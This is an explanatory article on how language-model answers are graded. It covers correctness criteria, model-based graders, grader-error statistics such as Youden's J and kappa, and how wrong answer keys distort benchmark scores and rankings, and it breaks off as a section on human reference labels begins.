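# Grading language-model answers: estimated ground truth, model-based graders and the effect of grader error on reported metrics

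## What counts as a correct answer, and how a grader's mistakes are measured

Developers measure how often a language model is right by giving it a fixed set of questions and grading each response. A model "scores 91%" on a test set when a grader has accepted 91% of its responses. The grader may be a person, a program that compares strings, or a second language model instructed to return a verdict (a model-based grader, also known as an LLM judge or autograder). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 81.3% scored responses at least partly by exact matching, 17.1% at least partly with a model as judge, and 13.0% with human ratings. All of these graders make mistakes, so the reported score is an estimate of the share of responses that are correct. Its accuracy depends on how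 the evaluator defines "correct" and how often the grader departs from that definition.

### Five responses to one question

A factual question can have several true answers. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) shows this with the question "When was Barack Obama born?" Suppose the test set stores "August 4, 1961" as the reference answer, the one graders treat as right, and there are five responses to grade. An evaluator could defend any of the four grading rules in the table.

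| Response | Exact match | Reference appears in the response | Same meaning, full date required | Any true answer; no commitment = not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "August 4, 1961" | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| "He was born on the fourth of August 1961" | incorrect | incorrect | correct | correct |
| "1961" | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| "Either August 4, 1961 or August 14, 1961, I'm not sure which" | incorrect | correct | incorrect | not attempted |
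| "I don't know" | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | not attempted |
| Correct out of five | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

If the evaluator divides by attempted responses only, the last column becomes three out of three, or 100%. Both middle columns come to 40%, but with different responses marked correct. A search for the reference string accepts the hedge, which contains the string, and rejects the paraphrase, which doesn't.

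A question alone doesn't determine how to classify each response, so evaluators write rules. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used set. The paper introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions, with a model-based grader that classifies responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader is instructed to judge equivalence by meaning alone, and to accept "Michelle" as the name of Obama's wife because a reader can presume the surname.

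How much detail an answer needs is harder to settle. Wei and colleagues dealt with this mostly through the wording of the questions, whose writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than "when". Yona and colleagues instead store a list of answers running from fine to coarse. They count a match with any of them as accurate and keep a separate score for informativeness, which falls as the answer gets coarser. Accepting coarser answers made little difference with ordinary text generation, because the models gave specific answers even when those were wrong. When the procedure returned whatever several sampled answers had in common, accuracy under the permissive rule rose by nearly 20 points on average. The rule also needs a limit. Yona and colleagues class "Earth" as a trivial answer to any question about where a person was born, even though it is true.

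Graders need a tolerance for numeric answers. The SimpleQA grader requires agreement to the last significant figure of the reference, so if the reference is "120k", 115k passes and 113k fails. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a 1,000-question revision of the benchmark, instead adds an accepted range to the numeric references: about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities, about 5% for very large ones, and an exact match for small counts. One response that gave the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 as 8,333, where the reference has 8,282, changed from incorrect to correct under the new rule. On a fixed set of 1,073 questions, switching to ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

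Hedges and extra claims have been graded in at least three ways. Wei and colleagues mark a response that names two candidates without choosing as incorrect, because one of the two contradicts the reference. Haas and colleagues mark it as not attempted, so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader that gives such a response a quarter of a point, but their human annotators judged about 69% of the few such responses in their sample correct.

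Haas and colleagues tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) tells the grader to mark an answer incorrect if it adds any false claim. That prompt also lists "incomplete" under incorrect, which would presumably cover the bare "1961". Wei and colleagues define an answer that gives only part of the reference and contradicts none of it as not attempted, but their own worked examples mark "Malia" alone as incorrect when the question asks for both Obama daughters. Strictness about additions can change scores considerably. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models and found that performance on questions drawn from Wikipedia fell by 21.7% on average when the dates mentioned alongside an answer also had to be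 right.

A model's rank can depend on whether the score counts questions it declined to answer. Wei and colleagues report both the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Haas and colleagues tested thirteen models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It ranked ninth when scored on all questions, with 19.2% correct, and second when scored only on those it attempted, with 54.1% correct.

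An evaluator who wants a single score can give one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability q, answering raises its expected score only when q − p(1 − q) > 0, which means q > p/(1 + p). At p = 9, the threshold is 90%. The choice of p reflects a judgment about how much harm a wrong answer does.

Correct answers can also go out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks against current facts and found that between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. These shares are approximate because their automatic fact-finding was right only about nine times in ten. Wei and colleagues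 tried to avoid the problem by including only questions whose answers should never change.

### The criterion and the two labels

These rules are all parts of the criterion, the statement of what "correct" means for a given test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a scheme from political science that helps to separate the criterion from the instruments used to measure it. It starts from a loose background concept, here "being right". Someone narrows this to an explicit definition, builds instruments to match it, such as annotation guidelines or classifiers, and applies them to get measurements. People can then debate the definition and the instruments separately.

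Once a criterion is fixed, every response has a true label: it meets the criterion or it doesn't. The grader's verdict is an estimated label, and it is an error when it differs from the true label. The same verdict can therefore be an error under one criterion but correct under another.

Feng and colleagues had annotators relabel 400 answers from EVOUNA, a public collection in which each answer carries a label for whether it agrees with the stored references. The annotators judged factual correctness, seeing only the question and the answer and looking up the facts themselves. By the weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, and about 4% of those it marks correct are factually wrong. These labels are mistakes if "correct" means "true", but many of them may be right if it means "agrees with the reference". Readers can't tell whether to count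 them as mistakes unless the evaluator states the criterion.

In practice, nobody can observe the true label directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the label that humans would give. This makes the mathematics tractable, but the labels then depend on human annotators, who also make errors. The definitions below assume only that true labels exist and that a careful enough check would recover them.

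### From item to metric

Each test item has a question and a reference answer. The model responds to the question, and a grader judges the response, usually with the question and the reference answer at hand. A metric then turns the grader's verdicts into the published number. The simplest metric is the raw score, which is the share of responses the grader accepts, reported without correction.

Errors can enter at every stage, from the problem statement to the grader's verdict. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports errors at most of these stages in an audit of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One item requires the perimeter of "the figure shown" but includes no figure. GPT-5 responded that the figure was missing, and the grader marked the response incorrect because it did not match the stored answer,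 23. Some items require a proof but store only a phrase like "Yes, proven", so a grader that compares final answers has nothing to check the proof against. Other stored answers are wrong. The grader may also extract the wrong final answer from a long response or fail to recognize that two fractions are equal. A yes-or-no verdict can also be unsuitable for problems that allow partial credit. On one problem that awards points for a close estimate, GPT-5's response deserved 18.44 out of 20 points under the problem's scoring rule but was marked incorrect.

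A grader's error can also cancel an error in the reference answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers that satisfy a divisibility condition, and its reference answer lists four pairs but omits others, such as (9, 2). GPT-5 gave the complete solution. GPT-5 mini, acting as a grader, followed its instruction to treat the reference as right and rejected the response. Omni-Judge, the model-based grader that came with the benchmark, correctly accepted the response, even though it didn't match the incomplete reference.

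Ballon and colleagues conclude that a benchmark is a triplet of dataset, model and judge. They had two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, mark the same answers from five models to the 4,181 problems that remained after cleaning. Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge's scores ranged from 12.0 points below GPT-5 mini's to 3.9 points above, depending on the model. Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers and found that, excluding faulty items, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. Omni-Judge's ranking therefore partly reflected which models wrote answers in a form it could recognise.

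A score is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with its grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments' AI bodies. It allows prompts to vary between models when the aim is to draw out each model's best performance, but scoring criteria and graders must stay the same in every comparison. It also calls for evaluators to check automated verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample.

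### One table, five statistics

Each response in such a human-checked sample has both a human label and a grader verdict. An evaluator can treat the human label as true and sort the responses into four cells by label and verdict. If the grader also has a "not attempted" verdict, the evaluator must first either treat that verdict as "incorrect" or leave those responses out. The counts here are for a hypothetical grader, called the example grader, on 1,000 responses, of which 800 are correct.

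| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | a = 760 | b = 30 | 790 |
| Grader rejects | c = 40 | d = 170 | 210 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the grader accepts, a/(a + c) = 760/800 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that it rejects, d/(b + d) = 170/200 = 0.85. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is their sum minus one:

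J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.80.

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdicts carry no information, because such a grader accepts correct and incorrect responses at the same rate.

Raw agreement is the share of all responses on which verdict and true label coincide, (a + d)/N = 930/1,000 = 93%. Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for coincidence. Write pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement to expect if the verdicts had the same overall rates but no connection with the true labels. In the table pₑ = 0.80 × 0.79 + 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.674, and

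κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.93 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.79.

Papers that validate a model-based grader often quote raw agreement, which can be badly misleading. A grader that accepts every response, the extreme case that Lee and colleagues also use, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. If the model under test is right 95% of the time, this grader agrees with the truth 95% of the time. Its J is zero, and so is its kappa, because the agreement expected by chance is also 95%. The example grader, which accepts 95% of the correct responses and rejects 85% of the wrong ones, has a raw agreement of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 94.5% on the same model. An evaluator choosing by raw agreement would therefore pick the grader that accepts everything.

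| Model's true accuracy | Example grader: raw agreement | Example grader: κ | Example grader: J | Accept-everything grader: raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 80% | 93.0% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 95% | 94.5% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 95% |

Kappa detects a grader that accepts everything, but it also depends on how common wrong responses are. The example grader behaves the same way in all three rows, yet its kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.58 because wrong responses become rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) also object in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa measures consistency between two annotators, neither of whom holds the truth, and that correcting for chance has no purpose once the true labels are known. They recommend J or, equivalently, balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity and equals (J + 1)/2. The difference a grader reports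 between two models is also the true difference multiplied by J.

One of their cases shows how raw agreement can lead to the wrong choice between real judges. Two judges looked for policy violations in a sample where 8.3% of responses contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scores higher on raw agreement, by 90% to 85%, but A scores higher on J, by 0.61 to 0.49. In 100,000 simulated evaluations, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement. The simulation drew the judges' error rates evenly between 0 and 1, so it included many judges that nobody would deploy, and the margin among plausible graders could well be different.

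Feng and colleagues scored several graders on 384 answers with fact-based human labels. Exact match accepted 1% of the wrong answers and rejected 82% of the correct ones, for a J of about 0.17. A model-based grader that saw only the reference list had a sensitivity of about 0.80 and a specificity of about 0.97. Its J of roughly 0.78 is close to the example grader's, though it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. Part of this strictness comes from how "correct" is defined. In the development data, 66 of the 71 errors from this kind of grading were rejections of correct answers, mostly where the references were incomplete. An evaluator who defined "correct" as agreement with the references would not count many of them as errors.

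J does not show whether a grader tends to accept too many responses or too few, which is a reason to report sensitivity and specificity beside it. If the example grader's rates were swapped, so that sensitivity was 0.85 and specificity 0.95, J would still be 0.80. But on 2,000 responses of which 1,900 are correct, the example grader accepts 1,820, for a raw score of 91%, while the swapped one accepts 1,620, or 81%. The two rates are also not fixed properties of a grader. The table assumes that they stay the same when the share of correct responses changes, which is true only if the responses within each column remain equally hard to grade. The gap between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini on the hardest olympiad problems suggests that they often do not.

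## Errors in answer keys

A grader that faithfully compares each response with the reference answer will repeat any mistake in that answer. A better grader doesn't fix this, and two graders that both follow the key will agree on the wrong verdict.

### How keys go wrong

Some stored answers are clearly wrong, sometimes because of clerical errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, an expert re-check of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects). The paper describes items where the original source gives B as the answer but MMLU stores C. MMLU's builders collected questions from freely available online sources with the help of students and documented little of the process, so such errors are hard to trace.

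In other cases the annotator didn't know the subject. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into SQL database queries. For a question about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, BIRD's annotators counted "K-12" pupils, which wrongly included kindergarten. They also left out Formula 1 drivers who finished a race one or more laps behind the leader, as if those drivers hadn't finished.

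Benchmark builders sometimes assign labels by a mechanical rule. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks, some of which test whether a model can pick the better of several responses. One response labelled as better claims that women in Japan take the lead in business meetings. Land and Bikel attribute this mistaken label to an automatic judge that favoured longer answers. Errors in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, also reappear in benchmarks built from it because nobody rechecked the source labels.

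An answer key can be correct but incomplete. Some questions require an answer with several parts, and the key includes only some of them, as in the Omni-MATH problem whose key omitted valid pairs of integers. Other questions have several acceptable answers, and the key lists only one or two. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that string matching against the short reference answers in NQ-open, a set of factual questions, rejected 37–39% of the answers that an audit counted as right. On two other datasets the figure was 4–13%. String matching itself presumably caused some of these rejections, which a grader that recognises paraphrases would avoid.

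Other questions have no correct answer to put in the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a GSM8K problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty. An MMLU problem refers to a curve "given parametrically by the equations" but omits the equations. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, deliberately includes questions that can't be answered from its passages. One worker changed "is" to "isn't" to produce the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

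Lastly, a key can be out of date. Usually the fact has changed, such as which country is the most populous, but sometimes the source has been corrected. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) studied errors that official bodies had later corrected, including one in a European Union regulation on food packaging. The regulation as first published made one test optional for a certain food, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. A key written from the first version would now be wrong, and a model trained on that version might well give the same wrong answer.

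### What a wrong key does to a score

Let *e* be the share of items whose key is wrong, *a* the model's true accuracy, and *m* the probability that the model gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key. If the grader follows the key, then

score = (1 − e)a + em.

If e = 0.05, a = 0.96 and m = 0.02, the score is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 91.3%. The next table splits the items by cause, assuming the model is as accurate on items with wrong keys as on the rest.

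| Key | Model's response | Share of items | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | right | 91.2% | correct |
| Sound | wrong | 3.8% | incorrect |
| Wrong | right | 4.8% | incorrect |
| Wrong | same wrong answer as the key | 0.1% | correct |
| Wrong | some other wrong answer | 0.1% | incorrect |

When 5% of the answer keys are wrong and the model's true error rate is 4%, the recorded error rate is 8.7%, more than double the true rate. The model was right and the key was wrong in 4.8 of those 8.7 percentage points, or 55% of the recorded errors. This share grows as models improve. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the same 5% of wrong keys accounts for only about 7% of the recorded errors.

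A perfect model never matches a wrong answer in the key, so it scores 1 − e, where e is the fraction of the key's answers that are wrong. On this test, that is 95%. To score higher, a model has to reproduce some of the key's mistakes. A score of 97% would require m, the fraction of the wrong answers that the model matches, to be at least 0.4.

The formula also explains why difficult tests tend to have more wrong keys. Suppose a builder makes a test harder by keeping only the items on which this model is marked wrong. That leaves 8.7% of the original items, and those with wrong keys account for 4.9 of the 8.7 percentage points. The share of items with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to 56%.

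The value of *m* depends on why the model and the key might share a mistake. A model that errs at random will rarely give the key's wrong answer to an open question, but it will do so far more often if it and the key draw on the same flawed source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* tested five models, without giving them documents, on 59 questions whose answers differ between the published and the corrected text. Of 295 answers, 57 (19%) gave the erroneous version, 70 gave the corrected one and the rest gave neither.

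If an answer key is incomplete but never accepts a wrong answer, a model's score is *a*(1 − *r*), where *a* is its true accuracy and *r* is the share of its right answers that the key omits. On NQ-open, *r* is about 38%, so a model that is always right would score about 62%.

### How many keys are wrong

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once leading models reach 90–95%, because they assume the remaining errors are mostly label noise. Vendrow and colleagues checked this on fifteen such benchmarks, taking random samples from the larger ones. They ran several leading models on each question and manually reviewed every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They removed faulty questions and, where only the stored answer was wrong, replaced it. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a score of 100% should be attainable.

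Cleaning the fourteen benchmarks without images removed 310 of 3,062 questions and relabelled only 26. Among these benchmarks, the reading-comprehension sets lost the largest share, 193 of 750 questions, largely because the questions were too open-ended to list every acceptable response. A set of questions about photographs lost 352 of 600. For most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' recorded failures came from label noise, much as in the worked example. The noise had also been hiding real failures. On most of the cleaned sets no model reached 100%, and when asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time.

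Tests written by specialists have been no more reliable. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of hard problems from undergraduate to research level maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the resulting update, published in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Jin and Zhu found annotation errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in a widely used subset of BIRD. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer SQL benchmark, they found errors in 76 of the 121 examples whose stored queries are public.

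### Where the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions across many disciplines. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading. The experts who reviewed the questions before release spent only a few minutes on each, and the rules didn't require them to check the answer fully.

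Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, answer and reference solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 items unchanged. In the second stage, two independent expert teams proposed repairs to the faulty items, models could add proposals, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. They repaired 1,143 items and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain.

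One correction to HLE's answer key concerns a method for speeding up text generation in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question asks how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original key gave slightly less than always, because of rounding differences on real hardware. The new key gives always, which is what the algorithm implies. An engineer who had measured the rate could defend the old answer, so whether it was wrong depends partly on how one reads the question.

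Zhai and colleagues then scored models on the text-only questions in both versions. The "repaired items" in the table are those where the researchers changed the question or the stored answer. The ratio is the gain on the full set divided by the gain on the repaired items.

| Model | Full set, before → after | Repaired items, before → after | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 0.26 |
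| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 0.26 |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points on the full set. The ratio of overall gain to gain on the repaired items is nearly the same for every model, which suggests that nearly all of the improvement came from the repairs and very little from dropping questions. If scores changed only on the repaired items, the ratio would equal those items' share of the test for every model. Dropping hundreds of uncertain questions would probably have helped some models more than others, so the ratio would have varied more.

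Zhai and colleagues don't report how much of the gain comes from corrected keys and how much from rewritten questions, but their fault counts suggest that the keys account for more of it. Among the items that failed the first stage, most questions were sound but only about half of the answers were. In mathematics, over 92% of the questions were valid, while 36.8% of the answers were definitely wrong. The released data mark which part of each item changed, so anyone with the models' responses could isolate the effect of corrected keys by scoring the items where only the answer changed.

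Models helped with the verification, which could have biased the new keys towards answers that models give. Zhai and colleagues treated model output as advisory and didn't count agreement among models as proof, but their figures don't rule out this bias. If repaired items make up about 26% of the set, as the ratios suggest, Grok 4.1 scores about 43% on the repaired items and 24% on the others, and GPT-5.2 scores about 52% and 40%. These gaps would appear if experts tended to accept repairs that several models had proposed. They could also arise because the uncertain items still have bad keys, which lower scores on the rest of the set, or because experts could only repair questions with a checkable answer, and those may be easier. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its rivals, so there is no sign that the new keys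 favour Alibaba's own model.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) provides direct evidence that an answer key built by a model can favour related models. In its task, models had to produce the word that fits a definition. Llama-3.1-70B rebuilt the lists of acceptable answers for 299 English items. Its list was identical to the original for 61% of items and longer for another 28%. For items that a model had originally failed, the model's most frequent answer was on the new list in 9–28% of cases, depending on the model, and the rate was highest for the Llama family.

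### Finding the faulty items

Checking every key by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors usually review only items where models' answers disagree with the key. The amount of disagreement they require strongly affects how many faults they find and how many sound items they review. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed an item if even one model's answer differed from the key, which catches most faults but means reviewing many sound items. They still treat their totals as a lower bound, since all the models may give the key's answer to an ambiguous question, leaving it unreviewed.

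Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint on MMLU on December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 of them, all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of those cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of these errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29.

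When all twelve models disagreed with a key on this test, the key was almost always wrong. But MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys. An auditor relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%. If unanimity also catches 40% of the errors that nobody has found yet, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 158 wrong keys in all, or 3% of the questions. This rough estimate is probably low, since the errors that experts notice are likely to be easier to catch by unanimity too.

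Unanimity is much weaker evidence on hard questions, because models can share a mistake. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and all the models agree on the true answer for 40% of those items. Let *v* be the probability that they all agree on the same false answer when the key is sound. The chance that the key is wrong, given unanimous dissent, is

0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95v).

With v = 0.002 this is 91%. With v = 0.1 it is 17%.

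Values of *v* well above 0.002 are realistic. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two of its three models were both wrong on a visual test, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% by chance. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers to a medical question often agreed. According to the answer key, 13–22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three ordinary test sets, and 79% were wrong on the hardest set. Some of the key's answers are doubtless wrong, but it seems implausible that this explains four in five unanimous answers being marked wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspect items, which found independent evidence that the label was wrong for only one.

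A more careful design has a separate model challenge each suspected error. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 answer keys. The model saw only the question, the choices and the key, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined each flag. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key, which happened for 125 of the 136 flags.

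| Group of questions | Audited | Flagged | Flag stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 68 | 60 |
| All twelve models missed the key | 107 | 68 | 65 |
| All twelve models matched the key (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, about 61% of the questions that every model "missed" had a doubtful key, which is consistent with the arithmetic of hard tests. The sample of 60 in the last row had no faults, but that is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5% in the group it represents. A model is also poorly suited to checking keys that every model accepts, because it is likely to share any mistake that led the others to accept a wrong key. The researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review. Until that review is done, the 125 flags rest only on the judgments of one model family, or at most two.

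Statistical screens use more of the response data than a simple vote. On a sound item, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key is suspect. The simplest version correlates success on the item with each model's accuracy on the rest of the test and looks for low values. Land and Bikel fitted a fuller model from item response theory, which psychologists developed to measure people and test questions together. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the key is

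P = c + (d − c) · σ(k(θ − b)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *b* is the item's difficulty, *k* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, *c* is the rate at which very weak models match the key, and *d* is the rate for arbitrarily strong ones. A hard but sound item has a high *b* and a *d* near 1. A wrong key shows up as a low *d*, since no amount of ability helps.

Estimates of *d* tend to cluster at 0 or 1, which makes them poor for ranking suspect items. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and rank items by how much better the responses fit with *d* at 0. In a test on 114 models and 20,986 items, 95% of the 200 items ranked most suspect were mislabelled. The share was 91.5% when they ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, and 73.5% when they counted all models equally. Ranking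 by the simple correlation did as well as the full method on the first 100 items (98% mislabelled), but its share fell to 88% over the first 200.

The labels behind these percentages came from GPT-5.4, which weighed several strong models' judgments, so part of the agreement may come from biases that the models share. The method also needs many models. With only seven, its accuracy on the top 100 fell to 71%, slightly below that of plain disagreement. It also can't distinguish a wrong key from a trick question that misleads strong models while weak ones guess. Land and Bikel treat the ranking as a list of questions to review.

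An auditor can avoid voting if a program can test the answer key. Jin and Zhu built an agent that checks each stored query by running trial queries on the database, for about 44 cents per BIRD example. It flagged 274 of the 498 examples, and experts confirmed 228 of the flags (83%). It also caught 138 of the 161 errors that an earlier human audit had reported.

In all of these methods, people make the final decision, and they don't always agree. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models to pick out suspect items from a test of which dictionary sense a word has in context. Three lexicographers reviewed each item independently, and two of the three had to agree. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. Their agreement on the hard items was only 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Some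 of those items may have no single correct sense to record in the answer key.

### When corrections change the ranking

On HLE, the repairs broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking but otherwise left the order of the seven models in the table unchanged. In the medical comparison, removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The only change in order there was between two DeepSeek models that had been tied, whereas the results on BIRD were very different.

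Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD examples at random, corrected the 48 that needed it and re-ran sixteen open-source systems on both versions. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh. Systems moved five places on average. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

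The score formula accounts for much of the contrast. For two models, the difference in score is

(1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂).

If both models match wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero, so the gap shrinks slightly and the ranking doesn't change. A less accurate model scores higher only if its rate of matching wrong keys, *m*, exceeds the other model's by more than (1 − e)/e times the gap in true accuracy. When 5% of keys are wrong, that multiple is 19, so a 19-point difference in *m* cancels a one-point lead. Jin and Zhu corrected the stored query in 41 of their 100 examples, and at 41% the multiple is only 1.4.

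The systems on BIRD also differed in how often they repeated the annotators' errors. On twelve examples, CHESS went from wrong to right when Jin and Zhu corrected only the stored query. In eleven of them, its original query already matched the corrected one. In five, the annotators had forgotten to count each item only once. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake on two examples and lost credit for both after the correction. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 52%. Land and Bikel found a more extreme case among reward models, which score responses for use in training. Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them, but it's impossible to tell which from the responses alone.

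Wrong keys explain only part of the change in rankings on BIRD. Jin and Zhu also rewrote the question in 19 examples and the accompanying background knowledge in 17, so the systems were tested on partly different inputs. When people corrected only the stored queries, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one, which suggests that the rewording mattered too. With only 100 examples in the sample, each is worth a full point, and a few can move a system several places when scores are close. But sampling can't explain most of the change, because the ranking on those 100 examples before correction correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534.

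Even a small share of wrong answer keys can change a ranking when the top models have nearly equal scores. On the word-sense test, the best models score around 95%, and Philippov and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the top three model families. With 5% of keys wrong, a true lead of 0.2 percentage points disappears if the weaker model matches the wrong keys about four percentage points more often than the stronger one.

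## Human judgments as the reference

Evaluators usually measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity against human labels that they treat as true, as Lee and colleagues do. This works when labellers almost never make mistakes. Otherwise, their mistakes count against the grader, and when the model being graded is accurate, even a few can make a good grader look bad.

### How people produce the labels

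Researchers often label the sample themselves. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, a 2026 audit of bias in model answers, five annotators, four of whom were authors, rated 198 responses. Other researchers recruit specialists. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) had six medical experts mark model answers to open-ended exam questions. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response meets a stated requirement.

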